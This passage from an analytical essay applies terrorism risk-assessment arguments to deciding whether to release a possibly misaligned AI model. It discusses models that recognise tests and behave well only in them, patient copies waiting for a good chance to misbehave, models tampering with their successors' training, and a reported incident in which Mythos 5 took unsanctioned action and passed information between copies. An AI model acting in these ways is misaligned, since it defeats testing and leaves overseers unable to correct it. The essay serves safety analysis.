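The developer doesn't always need to know the recognition rate. Suppose she can release the model without restrictions, release it with limits on what it can do, or not release it. The limits would cost $60 million in lost revenue, and not releasing the model would cost $100 million. If the model is misaligned, it will cause $10 billion of damage without the limits and $500 million with them. The table gives all amounts in millions of dollars.

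| Option | Lost revenue | Damage if misaligned | Expected total if the probability of misalignment is 0.03% | Expected total if it is 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without restrictions | 0 | 10,000 | 3 | 450 |
| Release with limits | 60 | 500 | 60.2 | 82.5 |
| Don't release | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Unrestricted release has a lower expected total than release with limits if the probability of misalignment is below about 0.63%. After 100 clean tests, the probability is that low if the recognition rate is below about 98%. If the developer had good evidence that the rate was 95% or lower, she could rely on the tests and release the model without restrictions. If the rate might be anywhere between 95% and 99.9%, the best option depends on the actual rate, which she doesn't know. Release with limits is then the robust choice, because its worst expected total is the lowest of the three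 options.

She could instead assign probabilities to the recognition rates. If she gives 99.9% a probability of 0.1 and 95% a probability of 0.9, her probability of misalignment is about 0.5%, and she should release the model without restrictions. If she gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, her probability of misalignment is about 1%, and she should impose the limits. A robust decision is better when she has no evidence for choosing 0.1 over 0.2 and the possible damage is very large. But if the recognition rate is 95%, the limits will cost about $57 million more than they save. For a model that could do only minor damage, this caution would be wasteful.

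Limits on what a model can do reduce the damage whatever its aims are, just as guards at both ferry terminals did. Touzet and colleagues studied the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors and found that each combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. They recommend the same for AI but accept that strong guarantees are difficult while developers can't fully explain how their models work.

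Analysts may also be able to agree on a decision without agreeing on the risk. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models with different assumptions. Two models could give very different figures for annual damage but still rank the same safeguard as the most valuable.

### Can a model be patient?

Brown and Cox's patient attacker watches his chance of success and strikes only when it is high. Copies of an AI model will together behave like this attacker if every copy follows a rule such as "act if the chance of success is at least 0.9". The copies don't need to remember earlier tasks, which AI models often can't do.

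A widely used model also loses very little by waiting for a good enough opportunity. Suppose only one task in 100,000 offers one. A model that does a million tasks a month would get about ten such opportunities in that time. A terrorist group that got one chance a day, with the same odds, would wait an average of about 270 years for one.

A misaligned model that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave is harder to catch in tests. The example of 100 clean tests assumed that the model misbehaved in every test it didn't recognise. If it recognised 95% of tests and only a tenth of the rest offered an opportunity worth taking, it would misbehave in only 0.5% of all tests. The probability of misalignment after 100 clean tests would then be about 3.1%, a hundred times higher than in the earlier example. Testers can offer better opportunities, but a model might recognise an unusually good one as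 a test.

However, the argument holds only if the model judges its chances well, and Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones. Developers also replace their models frequently, so a misaligned model whose aims depended on its own continued use might act on a poor opportunity instead of waiting for a better one.

### Copies that act alike

Cox's objection to multiplying separate averages is especially relevant to AI, because one company may run thousands of copies of the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a copy will take part in an attack, and the attack works only if at least 50 of 1,000 copies take part. If the copies act independently, the chance that at least 50 take part is less than one in a quadrillion. If they all do the same thing, it is 1%. The expected number of copies taking part is ten in both cases.

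Real copies will probably fall between these extremes. They share any misalignment that came from their training, but they receive different instructions and information. In the July incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in only about a fifth of its runs, so shared training didn't make every copy act alike.

The steps of an attack can also be correlated. Suppose a model has to complete three steps, and analysts think it is equally likely to be skilled, with a 0.9 chance of completing each, or unskilled, with a 0.1 chance. The average chance for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.125. The correct chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365, nearly three times as high.

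According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, although this is seldom justified. For example, they expect an AI model that is good at writing malicious software to be good at avoiding detection too. But accounting for these correlations takes a lot of information. A risk model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45, so analysts with little data may do better with fewer inputs.

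Touzet and colleagues give another reason why attempts may not be independent. In their example, an attacker whose first 100 attempts at phishing have failed uses what he learned to improve the 101st. Analysts who treat the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. Copies of a model could also learn from earlier failures if they can leave information for one another, as they did in the July incident.

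### The case against treating a model as an adversary

Ezell and colleagues objected that real terrorists don't always choose the most damaging attack. An AI model may do so even less reliably, because it may not have stable aims.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in consistent ways. They generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

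error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always makes the same mistake has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample.

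Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, an event tree may work better for AI models than it did for terrorists, and most of the critics' arguments would matter much less.

But high error-incoherence doesn't show that a model's failures are accidental. Suppose a model should never take a certain action, and an analyst scores each run as 1 if the model takes it and 0 if it doesn't. If the model takes the action in 10% of runs, its average score is 0.1. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so 90% of its error counts as incoherent. The result is the same whether the failures are random or occur in exactly those runs where the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. To tell the difference, the analyst would have to look for something the failures have in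 common.

The models in the study were also older than the ones AISI tested in 2026. One of the models AISI tested, Mythos 5, was so consistent that it continued its attack despite every hint that the target was real. This doesn't prove that it had a stable aim of its own, since it may just have been persisting with its assigned task.

The critics' main arguments require only that the model's behaviour depends on the defences against it or on whether it recognises a test, so they can apply even if the model has no stable aim. Training could produce this dependence without giving the model any long-term plan, for example by rewarding good behaviour only in situations that look like tests. Developers can look for it by comparing how often the model misbehaves with and without visible monitoring. If the rates are the same, treating the model's actions as chance events may do little harm, although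 a model that recognised both versions as tests might also produce equal rates.

Developers who find misbehaviour can also retrain the model and test it again, which is perhaps the biggest difference from terrorism. A government can try to deter a terrorist group or arrest its members, but it can't rewrite their aims.

But the developer has to find the misbehaviour first. A misaligned model that recognises 99.9% of tests has less than a 10% chance of misbehaving in any of 100 tests. Retraining might also teach the model to recognise the test it failed without correcting its aims. If there is a 20% chance of this, repeating the same test won't change that probability, because the model will pass whether or not the retraining worked. The probability that it is still misaligned stays at 20% until she finds a test it doesn't recognise.

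Retraining is even less reassuring if models help to train their successors. *AI Integrity* warns that a misaligned model might tamper with this training to pass on its aims. Then the probability that the successor is misaligned would depend partly on an adversary's choices, and the committee's objection would apply to that probability too.

The table shows how far each argument applies and on what condition.

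| Argument from the terrorism dispute | Does it apply to a misaligned model? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts should calculate attack probabilities instead of assuming them | Fully to the probability of an attempt, but generally not to the probability of misalignment | The model's behaviour depends on its defences |
| An adversary may react to the assessment | Fully | The model recognises tests and behaves differently in them |
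| An adversary may have private information | Fully | The developer can't measure how often the model recognises tests |
| A patient adversary waits for a good opportunity | Partly | Copies of the model follow the same rule and can judge their chances |
| Multiplying averages is wrong when the factors are correlated | Fully to misalignment, partly to actions | Copies share their training but receive different information |
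| Attack probabilities are valid for a stated baseline | Partly, but more than for terrorists | The model behaves in tests as it does in use, and the developer repeats the tests after every change |
| Real attackers don't optimise | Partly | The model's failures don't depend on its defences or on whether it recognises a test |
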